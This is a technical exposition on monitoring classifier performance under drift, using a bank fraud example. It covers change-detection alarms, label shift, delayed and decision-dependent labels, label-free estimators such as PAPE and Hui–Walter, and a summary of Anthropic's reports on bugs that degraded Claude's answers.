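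The test on the ratio uses the same allowance and threshold as the earlier tests, which makes comparing their delays somewhat unfair. When the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, an error estimate rises by 0.15, while the ratio can rise from 1 to well above 2. The ratio reaches the same threshold much more easily, so part of its faster detection probably comes from a looser test.

The experiment included only abrupt changes, so it can't show whether jumps are harder to detect than slow drift.

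### When slow drift is harder

Slow drift is usually harder to detect than an abrupt shift. Suppose the bank applies the Page–Hinkley test directly to its outcomes, with the same settings as in the experiment, after 32,000 payments at an error rate of 5%. If the rate jumps to 20%, the alarm comes after about 2,200 payments, ignoring noise. If the rate takes 10,000 payments to rise to 20%, the alarm comes after about 12,000, when the rise is over. If it takes 100,000 payments, there is no alarm, because the test's average rises too and the error rate never exceeds it by more than 10 points.

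An alarm that compares the last 1,000 payments with the 1,000 before them has a similar weakness. During the rise over 10,000 payments, the expected difference is always 1.5 points. Noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms will probably miss the rise.

Comparing recent outcomes with a fixed reference, such as the original error rate, avoids this problem because evidence accumulates for as long as the rise continues. If we add up the divergences from 5% as the rate rises over 10,000 payments, they reach 13.8 after about 2,740 payments, when the error rate is 9.1%. After a jump to 20%, they reached it in 99 payments. The bank would have about 56 extra errors before the alarm with the slow rise, and 15 with the jump.

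A fixed reference doesn't help much if the alarm is designed for the wrong size of change. The CUSUM for a jump to 20% tends to fall whenever the error rate is below about 11%. If the rate rises slowly to 8% and stays there, that alarm would typically take tens of thousands of payments to go off. The limit for an alarm designed for 8% is about 1,700 payments.

Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) compared sudden and gradual drift in *AdaptLSTM*. They trained a neural network to forecast the workload of 301 machines at the Chinese company Alibaba, then ran a test of 301 steps in which they increased the scale of the data by half, either at the midpoint (sudden drift) or over the whole test (gradual drift). Their system updated the network only when its average recent error exceeded a reference value. They compared this with updating after every step.

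Under sudden drift, the system achieved 70% of the improvement from constant updating, but under gradual drift it achieved only 36%. Miao and colleagues explain that sudden drift concentrates the signal in time, so the detector reacts promptly. On a second data set with much larger changes, both shares were about 93%, so gradual drift seems to be a disadvantage mainly when the signal is weak.

They also tried ADWIN and another standard detector, DDM, and neither detected drift in any of the tests. This is little evidence about how the kinds of drift differ, because ADWIN had no realistic chance of detecting either. On the first data set, the average forecast error rose by only about 5%, or 2.5% of the range to which they scaled the errors for ADWIN. With 301 steps and their most permissive setting, a change at the midpoint would have to move the average by about 26% of that range for ADWIN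 to detect it.

### The cost over a long period

Slow drift can also cause more total estimation error than a jump over a long enough period. In a stream of T outcomes where the error rate jumps M times and is otherwise constant, a monitor that knew the jump times could start a new average after each one. An average of n outcomes has a typical error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of one outcome, and these errors add up to about 2s√n over a period of length n. With M jumps at equal intervals, the total is of order √(MT). Komiyama and colleagues showed that ADWIN achieves the same order of total error, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the jump times.

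A drift budget limits the total amount of movement instead of the number of jumps. Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, defines it as the sum of the distances between the distributions at successive steps. For a monitor, we can use the sum of all changes in the error rate, V. If the rate moves steadily, it changes by V/T per step, and the cube-root law gives an error of order (V/T)^(1/3) at each step. Over T steps, the total is of order

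V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi obtained the same powers of V and T for a related problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards drift.

If the model's error rate changes by a fixed total amount over T payments, the total error of the running estimate grows like T^(1/2) with a single jump and like T^(2/3) with steady drift. The difference is small when T is small. If the error rate rises from 5% to 20% over 10,000 payments, the estimate's typical error averages about 1.0 percentage point with a jump halfway through and 1.3 points with a steady rise. Over a million payments, the averages are 0.09 and 0.28 points, so the error is about three times as large with the steady rise.

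(These figures assume that the monitor uses the best window for the steady rise, and that it restarts its average about 99 payments after the jump. The large errors during those 99 payments add only 15 to a total of about 890 for the jump, and the total for the steady rise is about 2,750.)

The two ways of measuring drift aren't equivalent for this purpose, since both streams have a budget of 15 points, though Du describes them as equivalent under suitable assumptions. The budget does the most harm when the rate moves in steps that are just too small to detect before the next one. With a million payments, that means about 60 steps of a quarter of a point, one every 17,000 payments. For the monitor, this is practically the same as a steady rise.

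Abrupt shifts therefore cause larger errors in the running estimate immediately after the change, but they are usually easier to detect than slow drift. Over a long period, a single jump can also cause less total error than slow drift. This does not apply to frequent large jumps, which leave the monitor little time to recover.

### Degraded answers from Claude

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain about worse answers. According to Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025), a bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact increased on 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model from 26 August to 5 September.

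A bug at Anthropic initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial rewrite of the company's technical account. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* attributes the increase to a change in how the company distributed requests among its servers. InfoQ also reported that the problem had at first looked like normal variation in performance.

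The bug began with a small step and later became much worse. Nobody published error rates, but we can roughly estimate the difference by assuming that a normal answer is wrong 5% of the time and an affected one 50% of the time. If 0.8% of answers are affected, the overall error rate rises to only 5.4%, and the lower limit on the detection delay is about 100,000 scored answers when one false alarm is allowed per million. If 16% are affected, the error rate rises to 12.2% and the limit falls to about 350.

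The timing fits this pattern. The small step lasted 24 days, and the fix came six days after the large one. But this is weak evidence, because a second bug was active at the same time and the company says detailed user reports helped it find the causes.

Several abrupt changes can also look like gradual drift when a monitor combines their effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tool in March and April 2026. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, another made the model lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and the third added an instruction to keep answers short. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and user reports of them were hard to distinguish from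 normal variation in feedback.

Separate error estimates for different parts of the traffic would make such steps much easier to see. In the Sonnet 4 example, the error rate among requests affected by the bug jumps from 5% to 50%. If the monitor kept a separate estimate for the servers that handled them, the limit would be 17 scored answers from those servers. Those servers produce 0.8% of all scored answers, so 17 would arrive within about 2,100 answers overall, compared with about 100,000 for the combined estimate. Each group of servers could have one false alarm per million of its own answers without raising the overall rate above one per million.

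But the operator has to choose the right groups beforehand. The bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning occurred only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Separate estimates for each server would not have isolated those sessions.

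## Late labels, missing labels and changing class balance

The examples so far assumed that the bank learns the true label of every payment immediately. In practice, a bank often learns of a fraud weeks later, when the customer disputes the payment, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Even if the bank had every true label immediately, the error rate could rise just because the mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments had changed.

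### The same classifier with fewer positives

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of fraudulent payments (its recall) and passes 70% of legitimate ones (its specificity). If θ is the class prior of fraud, then

accuracy = θ·recall + (1−θ)·specificity

precision = θ·recall / [θ·recall + (1−θ)·(1−specificity)]

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. When θ drops from 50% to 10%, accuracy falls from 80% to 72% and precision from 75% to 25%. (Fraud is much rarer than this in practice, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

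The error rate has risen from 20% to 28%, so a running estimate should rise too, with the usual lag. That doesn't mean the classifier has become worse. If the bank replaced it with one that passes every payment, the error rate would fall to 10%, but the bank would catch no fraud.

The change in accuracy equals recall minus specificity, multiplied by the change in the positive class's prior. Here that is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, a drop of 8 percentage points. If recall and specificity are equal, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of two round clouds of points, accuracy doesn't change.

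Recall and specificity don't depend on the class balance because each is an average within one class. Both stay constant when the proportion of fraudulent payments changes, as long as fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before. Researchers call this kind of change label shift.

Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier with 85% recall and specificity, then cut the share of positives from 50% to 5%. Recall, specificity and accuracy changed by less than one point, but F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell from 0.85 to 0.36. In another simulation, a real change in the relationship between inputs and labels lowered F1 by a similar amount, so an operator who watches only F1 can't tell such a change from a shift in class balance.

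### A separate memory for each class

Recall and specificity do not depend on the prior at any one moment, but running estimates of them may. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 50% at the same time as the prior falls from 50% to 10%, and the bank uses a window of 1,000 payments. When half the window is new, it contains 250 old frauds, of which the classifier caught 225, and 50 new ones, of which it caught 25. The window's recall is 250/300, or 83%. A plain average of the old and new recall would be 70%, so the estimate is too high partly because fraud used to be more common.

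Prati and de Faria avoid this by giving each class its own fading average, so the recall estimate changes only when a positive arrives and the specificity estimate only when a negative does. However, the recall estimate reacts slowly when positives are rare. With α = 0.98, old outcomes lose half their weight after about 34 positives, or about 690 payments if 5% are fraudulent.

They built an alarm on these two estimates. It divides each estimate's squared distance from a reference value by the variance, and goes off when the two results add up to more than a threshold. The standard threshold for a single check gave a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs in which nothing changed, because each run contains hundreds or thousands of checks. They therefore used simulations to find thresholds that gave a false alarm in 5% of such runs.

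The table compares this alarm with the same alarm run on estimates that share one memory, and with DDM, which monitors the error rate. "Extra false alarms" means how much more often a run contains an alarm when only the class prior changes than when nothing changes. The real data are streams that Prati and de Faria resampled from Elec2, Airlines and NSL-KDD, a network-intrusion data set.

| Alarm | Extra false alarms, simulated | Extra false alarms, real data | Detects a 20-point drop in specificity | Detects a 20-point drop in recall |
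|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each class | −0.2 points | −1.0 points | 86% | 53% |
| Shared memory | +6.4 points | +7.2 points | 74% | 53% |
| DDM on the error rate | +4.5 points | not tested | 93% | 41% |

(The last two columns are for the simulated streams.)

Some cases were much worse than the averages. DDM had no extra false alarms when recall and specificity were equal, but it had up to 70 points more when recall was 90% and specificity was 70%, as in the bank's example. The shared memory had up to 50 points more.

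Separate memories can't make up for a lack of positives. In the shorter simulated streams, the alarm detected a 20-point drop in recall 85% of the time when half of the examples were positive. When only 5% were positive, leaving about 25 positives after the change, it detected the drop 19% of the time.

The alarm also assumes independent outcomes, which the resampled streams provide. When Prati and de Faria kept the original order, the alarm went off in 99% of the Elec2 runs without any injected change. Correcting for dependence with the factor κ reduced that rate to 22–25%, but the alarm then detected at most 29% of the injected changes, down from more than 90%. Prati and de Faria attribute the remaining false alarms to real drift within the classes, which they couldn't separate from the changes they were testing.

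With more than two classes, specificity can again depend on the class proportions. Suppose a classifier mistakes class C for class A a quarter of the time but never mistakes B for A. If C grows from 25% to 37.5% of the data at B's expense, the specificity for A falls from 87.5% to 81.3%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking, for each true class, how often the classifier predicts each label. In simulations where the classifier confused each class with only one other, alarms based on recall and specificity had 33 to 40 percentage points of extra false alarms at α = 0.98. With the recommended method, the figure stayed within 3 points of zero.

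### Windows without a single fraud

If outcomes are independent, a window of length W contains no example of a class with prior θ with probability

(1−θ)^W

If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a window of 240 payments contains no fraud 9% of the time, and recall is then undefined (0/0). Keeping this probability below 1% requires a window of at least 459 payments. But a window with a single fraud can only give a recall estimate of 0% or 100%. If the true recall is 90%, estimating it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points requires 36 frauds, or about 3,600 payments.

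Fraud often comes in bursts, which makes empty windows much more common. Prati and de Faria simulated two classes that each made up about 8% of the data. With a window of 60, the formula predicts that a class is missing less than 1% of the time, but in the simulation it was missing 57.6% of the time. Each class was in a quiet phase 83% of the time, and a quiet phase lasted 167 steps on average. Multiplying 83% by the probability that the phase outlasts the window (70%) and by the probability that no example of the class appears in the window during that phase (96%) gives 56%.

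They found the same effect, though smaller, in a public data set of 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 0.173% are fraudulent. The formula predicts that 17.7% of windows of 1,000 transactions contain no fraud, but the actual share was 38.1%.

Software often replaces 0/0 with a fixed number without warning. On the simulated stream with bursts, precision averaged over time and both classes was 0.39 when the software counted 0/0 as zero, 0.93 when it counted 0/0 as one, and 0.85 when it left out undefined values. Prati and de Faria had expected leaving them out to produce a smoother chart, but on NSL-KDD the chart was less smooth because the average jumped whenever a class entered or left it. The advantage of leaving out undefined values is that the monitor never reports a recall for a class without labelled examples.

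### Labels that arrive late

If every label arrives D payments late, a window of the latest W labelled outcomes covers ages from D to D+W−1. Under a steady rise of v per payment, the lag bias is

v·[D + (W−1)/2]

If labels arrive 5,000 payments, or five days, late during the bank's slow rise from 5% to 20% over 10,000 payments, the estimate from a 1,120-payment window is 8.3 points too low at the end of the rise, instead of 0.8. A shorter window barely helps, because even its newest labels are for payments made five days ago. The best length is now about 300 payments, and the typical error is still about 8 points, compared with 1.5 when labels are immediate. After a sudden jump, the estimate doesn't reflect the change for the first 5,000 payments. The CUSUM alarm that needed 99 outcomes would go off after about 5,099 payments.

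The bank could instead use whatever labels it has for its latest W predictions, but there may be few of them. For a class with a prior of 5% and a window of 60 predictions, the chance of having no labelled example is 4.6% without a delay and 16.6% with a delay of 25 predictions. If the delay is as long as the window, none of the predictions in the window have labels.

Delays can also differ between classes. Many banks count a payment as legitimate until someone disputes it. Until then, a fraud that the classifier missed counts as a correct decision, so the estimated error rate for the last few weeks is too low.

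In one simulated run, Prati and de Faria delayed the labels of positives by 60 steps and those of negatives by 5. Recall was 86% on the labelled examples and 71% on the full set. They attribute the gap to the excess of quickly confirmed negatives among the labelled examples. This seems doubtful, because recall is calculated only from positives. In 200 runs of another stream with similar delays, the average bias was only −0.3 points, so the gap was probably due to chance and lag.

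### Labels that depend on the decision

Missing labels cause a worse problem when the classifier's own decisions determine which ones are missing. Suppose the bank blocks every flagged payment and investigates only a random 10% of them, while customers eventually report any fraud among the payments that went through. For the classifier with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%, at a prior of 10%, the labelled payments would give these estimates:

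| Payments with labels | Recall | Specificity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 70% | 28% |
| Those passed, and 10% of those flagged | 47% | 96% | 5.5% |
| Only those passed | 0% | 100% | 1.6% |

This classifier mainly errs by flagging too many legitimate payments, and the bank has hardly any labels that would show this. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't change the estimates.

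If the bank knows that it investigates one flagged payment in ten, it can count each investigated payment ten times. This method, inverse-propensity weighting, gives the right cell counts on average, but the estimates are noisy because they depend on so few payments. It also fails if the assumed probabilities are wrong. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, investigators examined 30% of the flagged positives and 5% of the flagged negatives. Weights that ignored this difference made the recall estimate 23 points too high.

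### Probabilities in place of labels

For payments without labels, Prati and de Faria use what they call an interim estimate. When a payment arrives, they count it using the probability that it is fraudulent. If the classifier flags a payment with a fraud probability of 80%, they add 0.8 to the correctly flagged frauds and 0.2 to the false alarms. If the label arrives later, they replace these fractions with a one and a zero, and give the correction the weight that a payment of that age still has.

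The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 80% of the payments given an 80% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Classifiers' scores are often too close to 0 or 1, so Prati and de Faria adjust them using the labels that have already arrived. The interim estimate is then unbiased if, among payments with the same score and decision, fraudulent and legitimate ones are equally likely to have received their labels.

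On an artificial credit stream where the evaluator had labels for only 10% of flagged cases, using the labelled cases alone underestimated recall by 43 points. The interim estimate overestimated it by 1.3 points when the probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers deliberately distorted the probabilities, its bias grew in proportion to the calibration error.

The results on real data were mixed. The table shows the bias in percentage points when 10% of the flagged cases have labels. In the rows with a delay, labels arrive about 300 steps late on average.

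| Data | Recall, labelled cases only | Recall, interim estimate | Specificity, labelled cases only | Specificity, interim estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, no delay | −42.6 | −1.0 | +22.1 | 0.0 |
| Credit cards, delay | −41.6 | −14.0 | +18.3 | −0.1 |
| NSL-KDD, no delay | −23.5 | −0.4 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| NSL-KDD, delay | −24.8 | −0.4 | +2.9 | −7.4 |

On NSL-KDD, the interim estimate corrected the bias in recall but doubled the error in specificity. It also put precision about 9 points too low, although the labelled cases alone had given almost the right value. Inverse-propensity weighting always kept the recall bias within half a point, but the researchers had simulated the investigations and so knew each case's exact probability of being investigated.

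Calibration made a large difference on the credit card data. With the classifier's raw scores, the interim estimate of F1 was 0.95, while the true value was 0.01. Nearly all flagged payments were false alarms, but the classifier gave them high fraud scores, and the estimate treated those scores as accurate probabilities.

The interim estimate still lags when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, because the calibration uses labels that have already arrived. Suppose fraudsters change their methods overnight so that their payments look legitimate. The classifier passes these payments, the old calibration gives them a low probability of fraud, and the interim estimate counts most of the classifier's decisions on them as correct. The estimated error rate stays near 5% until customers start disputing payments.

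### Two classifiers and two populations

Some methods need no new labels. Hui and Walter proposed one in 1980 for evaluating medical tests when nobody knows which patients are ill, and Slote and Lee (2024) applied it to classifiers on a data stream in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*.

It requires two classifiers and two populations, such as customers in two regions. Let f₁ and f₂ be the classifiers' false positive rates, and m₁ and m₂ the shares of positives that they miss. In a population with class prior θ, the expected shares of payments are

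- both flag: θ(1−m₁)(1−m₂) + (1−θ)f₁f₂
- only the first flags: θ(1−m₁)m₂ + (1−θ)f₁(1−f₂)
- only the second flags: θm₁(1−m₂) + (1−θ)(1−f₁)f₂
- neither flags: θm₁m₂ + (1−θ)(1−f₁)(1−f₂)

The bank can observe all four shares without labels. They add up to one, so they provide three independent equations, but there are five unknowns. A second population adds three equations and only one unknown, its own prior, for a total of six equations and six unknowns. The equations still have two solutions, one with the meanings of "fraudulent" and "legitimate" swapped, and the user picks the plausible one.

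The equations assume that the two priors differ, that each classifier has the same error rates in both populations, and that the classifiers err independently of each other within each class. Slote and Lee tried to make the errors independent by training the classifiers on different columns of the data. This may not be enough, since a payment that is hard to judge from one set of columns may also be hard to judge from another.

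Their online version adds up the counts from the start of the stream. A change in the class prior does no harm, because θ becomes an average, but a change in the error rates breaks the assumptions. Suppose both classifiers have a recall of 90% for the first half of the frauds and 50% for the second half, and err independently within each half. Over the whole stream, each catches 70% of the frauds. If they were independent over the whole stream, both would catch 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them. The actual share is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53%, because their recall fell at the same time.

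If the false positive rate is 10% throughout, solving the equations with unlimited data gives a recall of 77%, above the 70% average and far above the current 50%. The method counts the extra agreement between the classifiers as evidence that both are accurate.

The drift can also make the error rates differ between the populations. If it affects half of the frauds in one region but only the last quarter of those in the other, the pooled recalls are 70% and 80%, but the equations assume the same recall in both. Using only recent counts would reduce both problems but make the estimates noisier.

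Slote and Lee streamed the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which cover 569 benign or malignant tumours, through a random forest and a support vector machine. The data had no natural populations, so an algorithm split them into two groups and redid the split after every new case, which often moved old cases from one group to the other. The researchers left out the first 250 steps because the estimates were unstable.

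| Classifier | Estimated balanced accuracy | True accuracy | True balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Slote and Lee compare the first two columns, but balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is a different measure from accuracy. The last column follows from the true error rates they report. The estimates are off by 12 and 15 points and rank the worse classifier first. Slote and Lee didn't introduce any drift, so drift didn't cause these errors.

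They also tried a slower, Bayesian version on fixed data. It worked fairly well on the tumour data. On the census data, where the classifiers predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, it estimated false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.0%, when the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%. Its 95% intervals missed all four true error rates, as could happen if the classifiers tended to err on the same people.

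### When only the inputs change

Other methods assume that P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Suppose the bank's classifier mislabels 2% of shop payments and 10% of online ones. If shop payments fall from 80% to 40% of the total, the error rate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. The bank can calculate the new rate from old labels and the new mix of payments.

Real payments have many features, so the bank can't simply count categories. PAPE, short for Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation, learns the change from the data. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe three steps:

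1. Train a second model to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If it gives an old input a probability h of being new, that input gets a weight of h/(1−h), multiplied by the number of old inputs over the number of new ones. In the example, shop payments get a weight of 0.5 and online payments a weight of 3.
2. Use the weighted old data, which have labels, to learn how likely a positive label is for each score that the classifier gives.
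3. Apply these probabilities to the new inputs and work out the expected share of correct predictions.

For accuracy, the error in the expected value is at most the average calibration error on the new data. PAPE can also estimate measures such as F1, but this bound doesn't cover them.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on United States census data, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and five kinds of model. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016 and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in chunks of 2,000 people. Removing unsuitable cases left 959 combinations of model and data set. They divided each estimate's error by the standard deviation that chance alone would cause in a chunk of that size.

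In the results from 2024, PAPE's average error for accuracy was 0.97 of these units. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed since 2016 gave an error of 1.62, and reweighting the old errors directly gave 1.04. An estimator that knew the expected accuracy exactly would still have an error of about 0.8, because the accuracy in each chunk varies by chance. PAPE and simple reweighting therefore both removed most of the avoidable error. Białek and colleagues presented PAPE at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

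Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, compared several label-free estimators on artificial data in which only the inputs changed. Averaging the classifier's confidence often beat more complex methods, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case. An estimator that works well on census data may therefore not work well on a bank's data.

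PAPE can also fail when P(Y|X) stays constant, if the new inputs are unlike anything in the old data. For example, if the bank starts accepting a new kind of payment, no reweighting of the old payments can represent it.

### Matching old inputs to new ones

Optimal transport pairs old inputs with new ones to minimize the total distance between paired inputs. A monitor can then give each new input the label of the old input paired with it. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) combines labels estimated this way with a calculation of how much each feature contributes to the expected change in performance. It also offers a version that needs no estimated labels and shows which features have made the model less certain.

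Copied labels are correct if an input keeps its label when its values change. Suppose inflation raises all prices by 10%, so that a typical fraudulent payment rises from $100 to $110. Matching would copy the label of the old $100 payment to the new $110 one, while PAPE would assume that a $110 payment is as likely to be fraud as it was before. Each method is wrong when the other's assumption holds, and the bank can't tell which one to use from unlabelled payments alone.

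A 2025 monitor for gradual shift uses optimal transport, and its error bound grows with time. This can happen if a monitor labels each day's inputs by matching them with the previous day's, because the previous day's labels may already be wrong. If each day's matching adds at most 0.1% wrong labels, the bound is 3% after 30 days and 36.5% after a year. Some mistakes may cancel out, but checking this would require new true labels.

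### An alarm without labels

Amoukou and colleagues adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's running-risk alarm so that it needs no labels after deployment. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions can be inaccurate, as long as they are usually higher for inputs with large errors.

They use a labelled calibration set to choose two thresholds. One defines what counts as a large true error, and the other defines which predicted errors make an input suspicious. They try a grid of threshold pairs and keep those for which at most 20% of the suspicious inputs have small errors. From these, they pick the pair with the highest power, which is their term for the share of large errors caught.

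After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs so far that are suspicious. It subtracts the share of calibration inputs that were suspicious but had small errors, and uses a confidence sequence to allow for chance. The alarm goes off when the result exceeds the original share of large errors by more than a tolerance. The guarantee against false alarms requires that the share of suspicious inputs with small errors, averaged since deployment, never rises above its calibration level.

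Amoukou and colleagues tested the second model on four data sets, covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most of the training data for some subgroups so that the first model would do badly on them, then gradually brought these subgroups back. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but its power still ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 both before and after the shift. After the shift, the share of suspicious inputs that had small errors was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

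Low power makes the alarm less sensitive than its tolerance suggests. The monitor counts only the large errors that it catches but compares them with all the large errors in the original data. Even with unlimited data, the alarm therefore goes off only if

power × (share of large errors since deployment) > original share + tolerance

Suppose the bank's error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 10,000 payments because more payments come from groups that the classifier handles badly. With labels and a tolerance of five points, the running risk passes the 10% limit after 5,000 more payments. With a power of 0.7, the average error rate has to reach 14.3%, which takes about 16,250 more payments after the jump.

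### Why some changes need labels

All these methods use the new inputs, the classifiers' outputs and old labelled data. Suppose the fraudsters' new tactics leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, but more of the payments that the classifier passes are now fraudulent. The bank's unlabelled data look the same as they would without the new tactics, so any label-free method gives the same estimate in both cases and must be wrong in at least one, no matter how much unlabelled data the bank collects.

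This is why Białek and colleagues say that estimating error without labels is impossible without assumptions. PAPE assumes that P(Y|X) stays constant, which rules out this change. Optimal transport would pair each payment with an identical old one and copy its label. The second model in the label-free alarm would predict the same errors as before and miss the new ones. The Hui–Walter equations would have the same solution as before, because the two classifiers would agree just as often.

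New kinds of fraud usually change the inputs a little, so a monitor may detect a difference. But it can't determine from the inputs alone whether the new payments are fraudulent.

Checking a random sample of payments avoids the problem if the choice doesn't depend on the payment or the classifier's decision. According to Prati and de Faria, the labelled sample then represents the whole stream, and the only drawback is a smaller effective sample size. At an error rate of 20%, an estimate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points requires 400 labels. With 1,000 payments a day, the bank would need 40 days if it checked 1% of them and four days if it checked 10%, plus the time each check takes.
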